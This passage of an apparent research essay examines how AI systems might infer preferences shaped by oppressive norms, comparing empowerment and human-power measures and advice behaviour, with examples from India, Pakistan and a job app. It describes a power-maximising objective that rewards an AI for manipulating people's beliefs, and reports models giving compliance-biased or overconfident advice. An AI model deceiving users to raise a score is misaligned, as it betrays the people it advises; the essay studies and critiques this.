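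Narayan calls such a choice a "bundle of elements" that a woman lacks the power to take apart. Suppose that the burqa itself is worth −3 to her, her family's approval 6 and the freedom to go out unrecognised 1. Wearing it is worth 4 in total, so she wears it. A system that observes only her choice can't recover the three numbers, because she always gets the elements together. Figures of 4, 0 and 0 would fit equally well, as would many others. A system that used 4, 0 and 0 would predict that she would keep wearing the burqa in a city where nobody knew her family. With the true figures, she would take it off there if her family's approval and her anonymity no longer depended on it.

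In this case, she accepts parts of the norm, dislikes others and would face a penalty for leaving, so "Does she accept the norm or fear the penalty?" has no single answer. A system can learn more by asking about each part.

When someone has very few options, the term adaptive preference may not fit their choice. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a student thesis, discusses a mother who can't feed her daughter and realises that the girl's survival depends on marrying a man with money. The thesis argues against classing such forced trade-offs as adaptive preferences, a term it reserves for psychological traits. The distinction matters in practice because food might be enough to change the mother's decision, whereas a preference that has become part of someone's psychology could persist after the shortage ends.

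### Whose choices count as her own?

Philosophers disagree about how free someone must be before others should treat her choice as her own. The most demanding views make autonomy depend on social conditions. Khader attributes to Natalie Stoljar the view that people are autonomous only if they can break oppressive norms without loss. A system that adopted this standard and gave weight only to autonomous choices would have to disregard the choices of everyone who faces a penalty for breaking such a norm, even choices they had thought hard about.

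Khader objects that such standards invite others to overrule the people they are meant to help. Overruling them can reinforce the idea that they are poor judges of their own interests, and can take away benefits they secured by complying with the norm. It also discards information, because a woman's resistance to a reform may show what is wrong with it.

Narayan proposes a much weaker standard for deciding when the state should leave people alone. A choice is autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion, even if she is under strong social pressure. By this standard, the Pirzada women's veiling counts as their own choice. The woman in Karnataka would not be choosing autonomously if she gave up her colleague because her brothers had threatened to kill him.

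Narayan objects to coercion, such as police forcing women to unveil, and supports giving women more options. Her argument therefore applies to an agent that quietly enrols a woman in an evening course on the assumption that she can't really want to stay at home, but not to a chatbot that mentions the course or a women's shelter.

*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Khader's 2011 book as a case for public institutions to intervene when people have adaptive preferences. They should do so in a way that is sensitive to culture and serves people's own deeply held desires to flourish, without denying their autonomy. The hard part for an AI system is learning what those desires are, because fear and habit have already affected the evidence it would use.

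### An alternative to satisfying preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this difficulty undermines the common aim in AI research of making systems satisfy their users' preferences. They point out that norms help to form preferences. A system can represent this mathematically by making a person's preferences depend on other people's preferences or on social norms. But they write that many norms are oppressive and shape preferences in ways that seem contrary to the person's interests. Even an accurate model of this influence can't determine whether the influence is good.

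A natural fix is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew more. This would help the shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it doesn't settle what to do when a preference has adapted to oppression, because neither the old preference nor the new one is necessarily better informed. Vasanti may have known everything relevant about her marriage and her chances outside it.

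They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to negotiate and agree on. It would not claim certainty about what someone wants, or assume that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When a choice was hard, it would help her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option was best. It would respect her underlying values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and leave room for them to change without manipulating her.

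This fits the case of the Pirzada women, since an assistant would have to keep track of several values at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest modelling decisions in stages, where people first judge options by each value separately and then weigh the values against each other. Such a model could represent that a woman dislikes the heat and values the elders' approval, without merging the two into a liking for burqas.

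However, the proposal doesn't resolve the central disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to support changes in values that happen in "normatively acceptable" ways, but people who disagree about a norm will often also disagree about which ways are acceptable. A father may attribute his daughter's obedience to a good upbringing, while she later comes to see it as the result of fear. A system also can't learn what she wants from the standards of a good assistant, which mainly limit what it may do while it remains uncertain.

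### Compliance as consent, and overriding what people say

Suppose 100 women never apply for evening shifts, 60 because they don't want them and 40 because they fear punishment. If the app treats compliance as consent and hides the shifts, the 60 lose nothing, but the 40 may never learn of a job they could safely take once their circumstances change. If it treats all the women as secretly oppressed and applies on their behalf, it exposes all 100 to punishment, including the 60 who didn't want the work.

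Correctly identifying the 40 wouldn't justify applying for evening jobs on their behalf either. If the penalty is certain, an evening job is worth −30 to each of them, so each is right to avoid it for now. But if the app knows that one of them is afraid, it could look for a way to reduce the penalty, such as an employer that provides transport and discretion, or mention the work again after she moves. For the 60, the same effort would waste time and could insult them.

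Mistaking fear for acceptance can also do harm beyond the app. If its operator told employers that women in the district don't want evening work, employers might stop offering it to them, and the next year's data would seem to confirm the claim. If the operator instead announced that the women were all afraid, it would wrong those who had thought about it and preferred to be at home.

Keeping the shifts visible and occasionally asking a question in private avoids most of this harm with few drawbacks. A woman who doesn't want the work can ignore a listing. But repeated suggestions would put pressure on her, and a notification on a shared phone could get her into trouble.

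If the app stores "Prefers day work," it treats a year of not applying for evening work as a fact about her character. "Did not apply for evening work while living with her in-laws" is more accurate and gives a later system a reason to ask again if she moves out. But it would also put her in more danger if her in-laws found it, so the app might do better to store only the dates and ask her about the rest.

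## How do formal measures of human power treat norms?

Some AI researchers propose that a system should preserve or increase people's power to reach many possible goals, whichever ones they turn out to have. A job app designed this way could stop trying to find out whether the woman wants evening shifts. It would try to keep evening work open to her even if she never took it, so it would matter less whether her liking for day work was an adaptive preference. But the app would need a measure of how open evening work is to her, and the best-known measures treat norms very differently.

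### Klyubin's empowerment

Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues introduced a measure they called "empowerment" in 2005. It describes how much a person's choice of actions could affect what she later observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the original formula as

max I(A₁…Aₙ; Oₙ)

where I is the mutual information, in bits, between a sequence of n actions and the observation that follows. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, here one that runs from her actions to her observations. If she has two possible actions with two distinguishable results, her empowerment is 1 bit. With four actions and four results it is 2 bits, and if everything she does has the same result it is 0.

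The maximum covers every way she could choose her actions. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the choice that reaches this maximum is not how the agent actually behaves. The measure therefore leaves out much of what a norm does. A woman who would never dare apply for evening work scores the same as one who applies whenever she likes, if applying would have the same results for both. The measure also ignores whether she would want those results. Suppose her in-laws lock her in her room whenever she applies. She can distinguish being locked in from an ordinary evening at home as easily as she could distinguish an evening shift from an evening at home, so she still has 1 bit.

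*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a system maximising empowerment can leave a person unable to reach any of her goals. In one example, the system can block all four of a person's possible goals while giving her control of seven switches unrelated to them. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or none, which gives her eight options, or 3 bits, per step and 9 bits in all. The system could instead freeze the switches and let her reach any goal with certainty, but this scores only 3.7 bits. A household can do the same by letting a woman arrange the kitchen however she likes but never letting her leave the house.

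The original formula also includes only one agent, so other people's reactions are part of the environment, like the weather. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent version doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents.

### Three places for a norm

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model starts from goals instead. A goal is a set of situations that would satisfy it, such as all those in which the woman has an evening job. For each possible goal, the system asks how likely she would be to reach it if she had it, and to answer that it needs a model of how people behave. Norms enter this model in three places:

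- μ stands for her beliefs about what other people will do. If she expects her in-laws to stop her, applying looks less promising.
- π⁰ is her default policy, meaning what she does out of habit.
- ν is the weight on habit, the probability that she follows the default instead of weighing up her options.

When she pursues a given goal, the probability that she takes action a is

π(a) = ν π⁰(a) + (1 − ν) σ(a)

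where σ(a) is the probability that she would choose a after weighing her options. It follows the same kind of rule as in the job-app example, with β again measuring how reliably she picks the better option. She judges each option by how likely it seems to achieve the goal, given her beliefs μ. The system then works out her real chance of success using its own estimate of what others will do, which may differ from hers.

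Suppose she has one chance to apply for an evening job and will get it unless her in-laws stop her. The chance that they would is 20 per cent, but she believes it is 90 per cent. With β = 4 and no habit, she applies with a probability of 60 per cent, so her chance of getting the job is 48 per cent. If someone tells her the true figure, the probability that she applies rises to 96 per cent and her chance of getting the job to 77 per cent. The men in Riyadh received a similar correction. If she also follows a habit of not applying half the time, her chance of getting the job falls to 24 per cent before the correction and 38 per cent after it.

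The model also assumes that she expects the worst action the system has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption to reward the system for making commitments, and don't claim it is realistic. An app that could notify her husband would therefore increase her measured power by binding itself never to do so.

### From one goal to many people

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build their measures in stages and derive most of the formulas from axioms. The first stage is goal-attainment capability, C. It is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if it doesn't hold and nothing further can happen. Otherwise,

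C(now) = γ × expected C(next step)

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later success counts for a little less. C is therefore a discounted probability of reaching the goal, given how the person, the system and everyone else will probably act.

Individual power adds up these capabilities over all possible goals, after raising each to a power ζ:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The axioms require the exponent ζ to be above 1, which favours reliable options. For example, a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can bring about any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. If each goal instead comes about with probability 1/k whatever she does, setting ζ = 2 gives her −log₂ k bits.

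The next stage combines everyone's individual power into an aggregate:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people. Those with little power contribute most to it, so raising their power improves P the most, and a larger ξ strengthens this effect. A final formula combines P over future moments, penalising unevenness and uncertainty. The system tends to choose actions that raise this long-term figure, but not always the highest-scoring one, because the measure may leave out something important.

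The aggregate across people matters because helping one person can reduce another's power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase a single user's empowerment in small grid worlds. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random, the trained assistant reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the conditions. They used a variant of empowerment based on people's actual behaviour, so a woman who always complied with a norm would score 0, whether she complied from fear, from habit or because she liked the result.

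### A norm measured in bits

Suppose the woman has only two possible goals, having an evening job and not having one. She doesn't have one now, so if she complies she is certain to achieve the second goal, and her capability for it is 1. She gets one chance to apply, and C is her capability to get the job. Without discounting, her individual power is log₂(1 + C²). The 2026 axioms don't strictly permit leaving out discounting, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do. The table compares her individual power with Klyubin's empowerment, calculated from what she would observe at the end of the evening. If the in-laws stop her "quietly", the evening ends as if she had never applied.

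| Situation | C | Individual power (bits) | Klyubin's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stands in her way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In-laws quietly stop her half the time | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| In-laws stop her half the time and lock her in when they do | 0.5 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Nobody would stop her, but even when she wants the job, habit keeps her from applying half the time | 0.5 | 0.32 | 1 |
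| In-laws quietly stop her every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-laws stop her every time and lock her in | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Individual power is 0 in the last two rows, as it should be. But it is 0.32 bits whether the obstacle is her in-laws or her own habit, though she needs different help in each case. A suggestion might be enough to overcome a habit, but it wouldn't stop her in-laws, and it would be reckless if they lock her in.

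The underlying model represents habits and other people's behaviour separately, so a system could still plan well if it had the right values for both. Those values are hard to get, for much the same reason that the job app couldn't distinguish fear from dislike. Klyubin's measure distinguishes habit from quiet obstruction, but only because it leaves habit out.

Squaring the capabilities also affects which norms a system would work on first. Raising C from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.04 bits, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.14. A system that could make only one of these improvements would help the woman whose family hardly objected rather than the one whose family nearly always stopped her. The aggregate only partly corrects for this when ξ is 1, and the two improvements count equally when ξ is about 2.

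The list of goals matters even more. If it contains 50 kinds of day job and a single entry for evening work, a norm that rules out evening work reduces her power by 0.03 bits. If it also contains 50 kinds of evening job, the same norm reduces her power by a full bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen list can distort the measure, and they suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal. The result would then depend on how finely the model's designer chooses to divide the world into states.

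The measure also doesn't account for how much a goal matters to her. Marrying the man she loves and owning a blue bicycle each count as one goal. Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could weight goals by what it learns about people's actual aims, but that would bring back the problem of learning from women who never apply.

### When the punishment comes after success

Suppose that instead of preventing her from working, the in-laws let her work but beat her when she gets home. In the 2026 equations, capability is 1 once she reaches the goal, and nothing that happens afterwards changes it. Her power before she applies is therefore 1 bit, the same as if nobody objected.

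The beating counts only through the long-term measure, and only if it leaves her with less power later. Losing her income or her freedom to go out would do that. Pain and humiliation would not, unless they also limited what she could do. A designer could add the goal "have an evening job and remain unharmed", for which her capability would be 0, but then the result again depends on the list. (Whether counting the beating at all amounts to accepting it is a separate question.)

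When punishments are very severe, the long-term measure can instead make a system extremely cautious. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper analyses whether a system should give someone a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. She can reach the equivalent of 100 goals while awake but only one in a coma, and having the pill adds at most one more goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the system provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below about one in a million per step.

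The same arithmetic would apply if the system could put the woman in Karnataka in touch with a marriage registrar, but her brothers might lock her up for life as a result. The marriage would add about one goal in a hundred, however much she wanted it. The system would therefore withhold the registrar's number unless the risk per step was also as low as about one in a million, which is again close to a hard constraint.

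The system's estimate of that risk might also be badly wrong. It does not infer anyone's actual goals, so when it calculates her capabilities, it averages her brothers' behaviour over all the goals they might have. If a brother has 20 equally weighted possible goals and would attack her in pursuit of only one, the calculated chance of an attack is 5 per cent, even though he has said he will never allow the marriage. His threat would change that estimate only if the model were built so that men who make such threats turn violent whatever their goals, for example through their default policy. The designer would need to know beforehand how often such men attack.

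### Planning around the norm or weakening it

Whether such a system would entrench a norm depends first on whether its model allows other people to change. If the in-laws in the model behave the same way whatever the system does, the system can't gain anything by trying to influence them, so it can only plan around the norm.

Suppose her in-laws stop every application for evening work, so that she has 0 bits of power. Finding her day work that she could accept or refuse would give her a second goal she could be certain of achieving, which would raise her power to 1 bit. This would be a real improvement, but it would not change the norm.

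If the in-laws can respond, the system has a reason to weaken the norm even if nobody tells it that the norm is unjust, because any increase in C raises her power. Heitzig and Potham allow for some responsiveness, since people in the 2026 model adapt to what they have seen the system do.

But a system with a responsive model might still plan around the norm. Persuading the in-laws to let her work half the time would give her only 0.32 bits, compared with 1 bit for the day work, so a system with time for only one would choose the day work. If it could, it would then turn to the in-laws, because doing both would give her 1.17 bits. The preference for reliable options favours accommodating the norm here, because changing someone's mind is usually less certain than avoiding their objection.

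Limiting the number of options shown could have a similar effect. In both papers, a system avoids overwhelming people with choices, and the best number is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about six for β = 2 and ζ = 2. With these values, a job app with ten kinds of work to show would do best to drop those the woman was least likely to get, which would often be the ones her family opposed.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) also warn that a model used to make decisions will sometimes influence what it predicts. The job app would do this if its operator told employers that women didn't want evening work.

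### Raising power by changing beliefs

A system can weaken a norm by telling people the truth about one another or by deceiving them. In the earlier example, the woman thought her in-laws would stop her 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 20. Telling her the true figure raises her power from 0.30 to 0.67 bits. Telling her that nobody would stop her raises it to 0.69, because she then applies even more reliably. The lie adds little here, but the measure does not penalise it, even though it would leave her unprepared for the one-in-five chance that her in-laws stop her.

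Heitzig and Potham concede that their system might manipulate what people expect of each other. In their 2025 example, two people each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the other succeeds with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6.

With correct beliefs, one of these two rational people cooperates and the other defects. But if the system leads each to believe that the other will defect, both cooperate, since 1/3 is better than 1/6, and both end up with 3/4. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the aggregate P is −1.8 bits when both hold false beliefs and −3.3 bits when both hold correct ones. Heitzig and Potham comment that the better total "might justify" the manipulation.

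A system with the same incentive might tell the woman's in-laws that the neighbours now accept evening work when they don't. If enough families believed this, the norm might collapse. But a woman who took evening work before the claim had spread would face neighbours who had never heard it. The incentive can also support a norm. If most people gained from the norm, the system could raise aggregate power by exaggerating how strongly the neighbours would disapprove of anyone who broke it.

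Both papers suggest a possible remedy, which is to penalise the system for any gap between what people believe about each other and what its own model predicts. This would discourage the lie about the neighbours and reward corrections like the one in Riyadh. However, the penalty depends on agreement with the system's model, which may be wrong. A model in which relatives are tolerant gives higher power scores than one in which they are violent, and Heitzig and Potham warn that flaws in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and so "wishful thinking". A system with such a model could sincerely tell a woman that she was safe when she was not.

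### A norm that helps most people and harms a few

Heitzig and Potham claim in both papers that their system would tend to follow social norms that generally help people attain their goals. In the 2026 paper, they list this among behaviours they hypothesise "without formal analysis", along with the claim that a simple system based on Klyubin's measure would ignore norms.

The 2025 paper works through one example, the norm of driving on the right. Most drivers expect others to keep right, so they keep right themselves wherever they are going. Collisions reduce people's later power, so the system keeps right too. This reasoning is plausible, but the case is easy because everyone benefits about equally from the norm.

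In a hypothetical household of six, each person has 1 bit of power until a norm requires the daughter-in-law to stay at home every evening. The norm reduces her power to 0, and the other five gain power because they can rely on her for meals and childcare. The table shows how much each of the five would have to gain before the norm raised the aggregate P, and gives the same figure for a village of 100 in which one person loses her only choice and the other 99 gain.

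| ξ | Gain needed by each of 5 relatives | Gain needed by each of 99 villagers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 bits | 0.015 bits |
| 2 | 0.66 bits | 0.022 bits |
| 3 | No gain is enough | 0.035 bits |
| 7 | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |

With ξ = 1, the value chosen in 2025, the system would count the norm as an improvement if each villager gained 0.015 bits, even though the norm takes away the woman's last choice. Each villager would gain that much from a third goal that he or she could reach one time in seven.

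Heitzig and Potham chose ξ to protect a person's "last" bit of power, and in 2026 they call their aversion to inequality rather large, but their proof covers only a limited number of beneficiaries. It guarantees that no gain to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for the loss of that bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For ξ = 1, that is one person. Protecting someone against 99 others takes a ξ of about 6.6, and against a million others about 20. A designer who wanted to protect small minorities would need to choose ξ based on the size of the population, and a very high value would make the system give almost all weight to whoever had the least power.

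Heitzig and Potham's reason for following norms also applies more widely than their claim. The system keeps to the right because people expect it to and doing otherwise would cause harm. The same reasoning applies to any established norm that people enforce, including one that leaves nearly everyone worse off. A household robot might serve the men first because the women would suffer if it didn't. The robot would have a long-term reason to weaken that norm, but only if its model included the possibility that the men could change.

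The experiments in these papers don't test any of this. The 2025 experiment had one simulated person behind a locked door, in a grid world where no one objected to her leaving. In all five runs, the system learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, say their guarantees hold for real people only as far as the model of human behaviour is accurate, and they don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective on its own.

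## Can penalties be counted as costs without endorsing the norm?

A household robot might serve the men first solely because the women would suffer if it didn't, even if its designers gave the rule itself no value. The cost model likewise treats a sanction as a forecast of what other people will do, much like a forecast of rain. The norm gets no weight in the system's values, and the system's advice changes when the forecast does.

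The user's own values are separate from the penalties she faces. Many of the Pirzada women cared about their elders' approval, and a system advising one of them should count that approval because she wants it, without adding extra weight on the ground that people ought to obey their elders.

A system can also give a norm weight by counting other people's feelings. Suppose it adds up the satisfaction of everyone affected. Marrying her colleague is worth 10 to the woman in Karnataka, but two brothers would each lose 6 out of outrage. The total is −2, so the system advises against the marriage even if the brothers would never harm her. To give the norm no weight, the system has to count what the brothers do to her and leave out their anger that she broke the rule. That anger exists only because they accept the norm, though anyone who thinks all distress counts equally will object to leaving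 it out.

### Describing a rule without accepting it

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained how someone can describe a rule accurately without accepting it. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* (1961), he imagines a gunman who threatens to shoot a man unless the man hands over his money. The man is "obliged" to pay because he fears being shot, but he doesn't have an obligation to pay. Some theorists had defined an obligation as a likelihood of punishment. Hart answers that a man can have an obligation to report for military service even if he has bribed the court and has nothing to fear. The likelihood of punishment therefore doesn't determine whether someone has a duty. A system could predict perfectly that the brothers will punish their sister without implying that she ought to obey them.

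Hart also distinguishes two points of view on a rule. People who take the internal point of view use the rule to guide their own conduct and treat a breach as a reason for hostility. From the external point of view, a breach is only a sign that hostility will probably follow. Hart compares this to watching a traffic light and learning that cars tend to stop at red, without grasping that drivers take red as a reason to stop. People who reject a rule but have to live under it also take the external view, and say things like "You will probably suffer for it if …". A cost model should phrase its warnings this way.

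The model still has to represent how the brothers see the rule. If they care most about what the neighbours think, a wedding photograph in a family group chat may be more dangerous than a certificate in a government office. A system that only counted past attacks could miss this. Hart allows for an observer who reports other people's acceptance of a rule without sharing it.

### Can the brothers stop?

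Her brothers have said they will never allow the marriage, and a hard-constraint model treats that refusal as a fixed feature of her world. The philosopher David Estlund gives a reason not to in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011). He accepts for the sake of argument that people are required to do only what they can do, but denies that being unwilling to do something makes a person unable to do it. On his account, a person can do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up.

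Estlund's example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to bring himself to do otherwise. Bill could easily take it to the dump, so he still ought to. The same would be true of each person if everyone had Bill's excuse. Estlund also mentions men who cannot stand to attend a business meeting with a woman. Their attitude is a constraint in some practical contexts, but it doesn't cancel the requirement to hold meetings without discrimination.

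Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, replies that Bill seems merely unwilling, so his case doesn't show what follows when someone truly cannot will an act. Gilabert offers a better example, a man so terrified of spiders that he can't even decide to brush one away from a helpless friend. Nicholas Southwood also argues that Estlund's objection fails, though he finds it instructive. This dispute matters little for the brothers, who need only leave their sister alone. Both Estlund and Gilabert would say that each brother could do that, unless he has something like a phobia or a compulsion.

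Under Estlund's definition, whether the woman is able to marry depends on when her brothers would intervene. If they would attack her after she had registered the marriage, she is able to marry, but an adviser who told her only "you can" would be reckless. If they would catch her on the way to the registrar, she may not be able to marry. The running example assumed that she gets the benefit of 10 whether or not she is sanctioned. If the brothers would stop half of all attempts, trying is worth 5 − 40p, and the break-even probability of the sanction falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent.

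### Constraints that change over time

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), propose one test that rules options out and another that compares how feasible the remaining ones are. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends their account and explains that only hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, make an outcome infeasible outright. Soft constraints, which include culture, institutions and other people's motivation, make it less likely, and people can sometimes overcome them. A model of marriage that treats the brothers as a hard constraint therefore puts them in the same category as the laws of nature.

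Feasibility also depends on time. Silva points out that someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it fluently today but might after studying it. Similarly, a marriage that is too dangerous now may be possible next year, after the woman has found work in another city.

David Wiens, another philosopher, objects that money, institutions and motivation are finite, so they impose hard limits too. Silva replies that some limits being hard doesn't make every limit hard, and that limits depend on who is acting. A woman who can't pay a lawyer may be unable to get police protection that her state government could easily provide.

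Gilabert warns against naive idealism, which pursues good outcomes that have almost no chance of happening, and conservative realism, which treats things people could change as fixed. The first resembles recklessness and the second resembles entrenchment. However, his examples are mostly strikers and party leaders, who can often share a risk with others, while the woman in Karnataka may have to face her risk with only her fiancé.

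### When the advice is still to comply

If the probability of the sanction is 50 per cent, the cost model recommends that she comply, as the hard-constraint model does. A harsher penalty also lowers the break-even probability, so people with the most violent families would be advised to comply even when a sanction is less likely.

Biased forecasts could add to the problem. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people and six language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, how observers would react to 450 breaches of everyday norms, such as wearing a brother's underwear. People chose "do nothing" 22 per cent of the time when the observer was a close friend or relative, 38 per cent for an acquaintance and 60 per cent for a stranger. The models predicted sanctions too often, and matched people's judgments less well as the observer became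 more distant. A system that weighed penalties using such forecasts would sometimes recommend complying with a norm when breaking it was the better choice.

But the raters reported what they expected to happen, not what anyone did. They also considered 73 per cent of the acts morally wrong, so the models' error could be different for a marriage that harms nobody. Lowering every forecast by a fixed amount would be dangerous, because ChatGPT's reply to the Afghan boy left out the death penalty.

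The best reply to the objection is that compliance is sometimes the right advice, but only because other people are doing wrong. *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund 2020) describes a professor who ought to accept a book review and write it. If he won't write it even if he accepts, perhaps he ought to decline. This second requirement is "concessive", because it arises only from his failure to meet the first. The woman has done nothing wrong, but her reason to stay away from the registrar is similar, because it exists only as long as her brothers are prepared to attack her.

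A system can make this dependence explicit by telling her what she could do without the sanction. Gilabert recommends keeping a judgment about what would be best if it were feasible, as well as one about what to do under present constraints. The first helps people choose among the options they have now and notice steps that could open up better ones. A system that stores only "advised against marriage" lacks the information it would need to change its advice.

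The system should also include steps that reduce her risk among her options. In the running example, cutting the risk from 50 to 10 per cent raises the value of marrying from −10 to 6. Suppose a year of preparation lowers the value of her outcome by 1 and has only a 60 per cent chance of achieving this reduction in risk. If it fails, she complies and gets 0, so preparing is worth 0.6 × 6 − 1 = 2.6 on average. A system that compared only marrying now with complying would leave out this better plan.

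Sometimes no preparation lowers the risk enough. The system then makes the same recommendation as the hard-constraint model, and differs only in the information it gives her and how readily it reconsiders.

### The person punished pays

The cost model subtracts 40 from her option and nothing from anyone else's, so its conclusion is always about what she should change, although her brothers are the ones threatening violence. Estlund's business meeting example shows how this can become unfair. If some clients refuse to meet women, a scheduling assistant that counts lost sales will send a man. The woman then loses the meeting and perhaps a promotion, while the clients lose nothing.

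Estlund mentions a related complaint by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that John Rawls's theory of justice seems to let talented people's selfish behaviour weaken its commitment to equality. The clients' refusal would have a similar effect if the company treated it as a fact to plan around and never as a choice the clients could make differently.

Something like this happens in ordinary advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compares advice from four inexpensive, widely used models with human comments on 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum. One woman's husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.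 Van Nuenen points out that this reply assumes the marriage will continue and makes her responsible for managing it. GPT-4.1-nano used phrases such as "understand his perspective" at 10 times the rate of the human commenters, and Ministral 8B at 32 times.

One defence of the cost model is that the system is advising the sister because she is the one who asked. Subtracting a robber's threat from the value of keeping a wallet doesn't imply that the victim is to blame. On Silva's account, other people's motivation counts as a soft constraint on a person, but her own does not. The brothers' hostility therefore limits what their sister can do, but not what they can do. If one of them asked the same chatbot how to deal with the wedding, it should not treat his anger as fixed and help him plan around it.

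An assistant can mention a penalty without endorsing the norm by naming whoever imposes it. If a woman asks about a marriage, "your brothers may attack you both" identifies the people responsible and lets her know whom to avoid, whereas "this marriage could be dangerous" makes the marriage sound like the source of the danger. An assistant working for a company whose client objects to a woman being sent can also recommend that the company insist on sending her or give up the client, so that the company takes the loss. A private user can seldom shift the penalty onto someone else, even when the assistant has named the people responsible.

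### Advice that sounds like approval

A user sees the advice but not the calculation behind it. "It would be better to wait until your family comes round" could come from a model that counts the penalties for breaking a norm but gives the norm itself no weight, yet it suggests that the family's consent is worth waiting for. Words such as "suitable", "realistic" and "can't" are similarly ambiguous because they can express either a forecast or a judgment.

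*What Did They Mean?* (2026) found that in 63 of 72 replies about ambiguous social situations, models recommended actions that presupposed one interpretation without enough evidence for it. One prompt asked whether a friend who hadn't repaid a debt had forgotten it or was avoiding the subject. Gemini hedged, then advised a direct but gentle conversation, as if the problem were an awkwardness the friends could repair. Admitting uncertainty at the start of a reply therefore may not stop the recommendation from favouring one interpretation. Similarly, a sentence condemning caste may have little effect if the rest of the reply takes the brothers' authority for granted.

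A reply can also leave the norm in place by not telling people they are allowed to leave. In van Nuenen's comparison, all four models classed 891 of the posts as describing some kind of harm. On a score for how strongly the wording favoured leaving, the human comments on these posts averaged 0.64 and the models' replies 0.39. The models' replies averaged 0.28 on posts where none of the models identified harm, so recognising harm changed their advice only a little. The models often told people what they deserved, but much less often told them they were allowed to leave.

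Van Nuenen acknowledges that the forum is not a model of good advice. Its users readily recommend leaving, which assumes that people have money and somewhere to go. If a system predicts that a husband will retaliate, it may have good reason not to advise leaving. It should then give that reason, so that the user doesn't mistake a warning about her husband for a judgment that she ought to stay.

### One reply in three versions

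Suppose a system estimates that the woman in Karnataka should not marry her colleague this month. A reply that accepts the norm might read:

> Marriage is a matter for the whole family, and going against your brothers would hurt people who love you. Give yourself time, and stay open to someone they can accept.

A bare cost model gives the norm no weight, but could still write:

> Marrying him would be very dangerous. It would be safer to end the relationship and look for someone your family can accept.

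The reasons have changed, but in both replies the colleague disappears from her future and the brothers' demand goes unquestioned. With the remedies added, the advice might become:

> You have the right to marry him, and if your brothers were no threat, you could set a date. But they have said they will never allow it, and they might attack you both. I wouldn't tell them or set a date yet. I'd work out with him who already knows, and make sure that photos and messages can't reach your family. I'd also ask a lawyer, from a phone your family can't check, whether the court orders and police protection in Karnataka's new law are available yet and whether the local police can be trusted. Is there somewhere safe you could both live, and a relative who would help without telling your brothers? If you can't find reliable protection, putting off the wedding may be safer for now, but waiting has dangers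 too. Your brothers would be to blame for the delay, not you.

The last version covers secrecy, legal protection, exit, allies and timing, and any of them could fail. The couple in Bihar had the law on their side and eloped, but the police brought them back. A relative who seems sympathetic may talk. So the system has to estimate how well each measure would work for the particular couple. The reply would also be dangerous if her brothers read her phone, so the system should first ask whether anyone else can see the chat.

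### How to test the proposal

A researcher could test whether a system gives a norm any weight by comparing a social penalty with a natural hazard. In one set of prompts, a woman considers an evening job, with a stated chance that her in-laws will take three months' pay. In the other, she has the same chance of losing the same amount because floods close the road. A system that gives the norm no weight should stop recommending the job at about the same probability in both sets. If it stopped at 25 per cent for floods but 15 per cent for in-laws, then at a 15 per cent risk it would be giving up an expected gain of 10 − 40 × 0.15 = 4, on the scale of the running example, to obey the in-laws. Part of a gap could be reasonable, since theft by relatives may hurt more than bad weather, so the researcher would also need to ask people how they compare the two.

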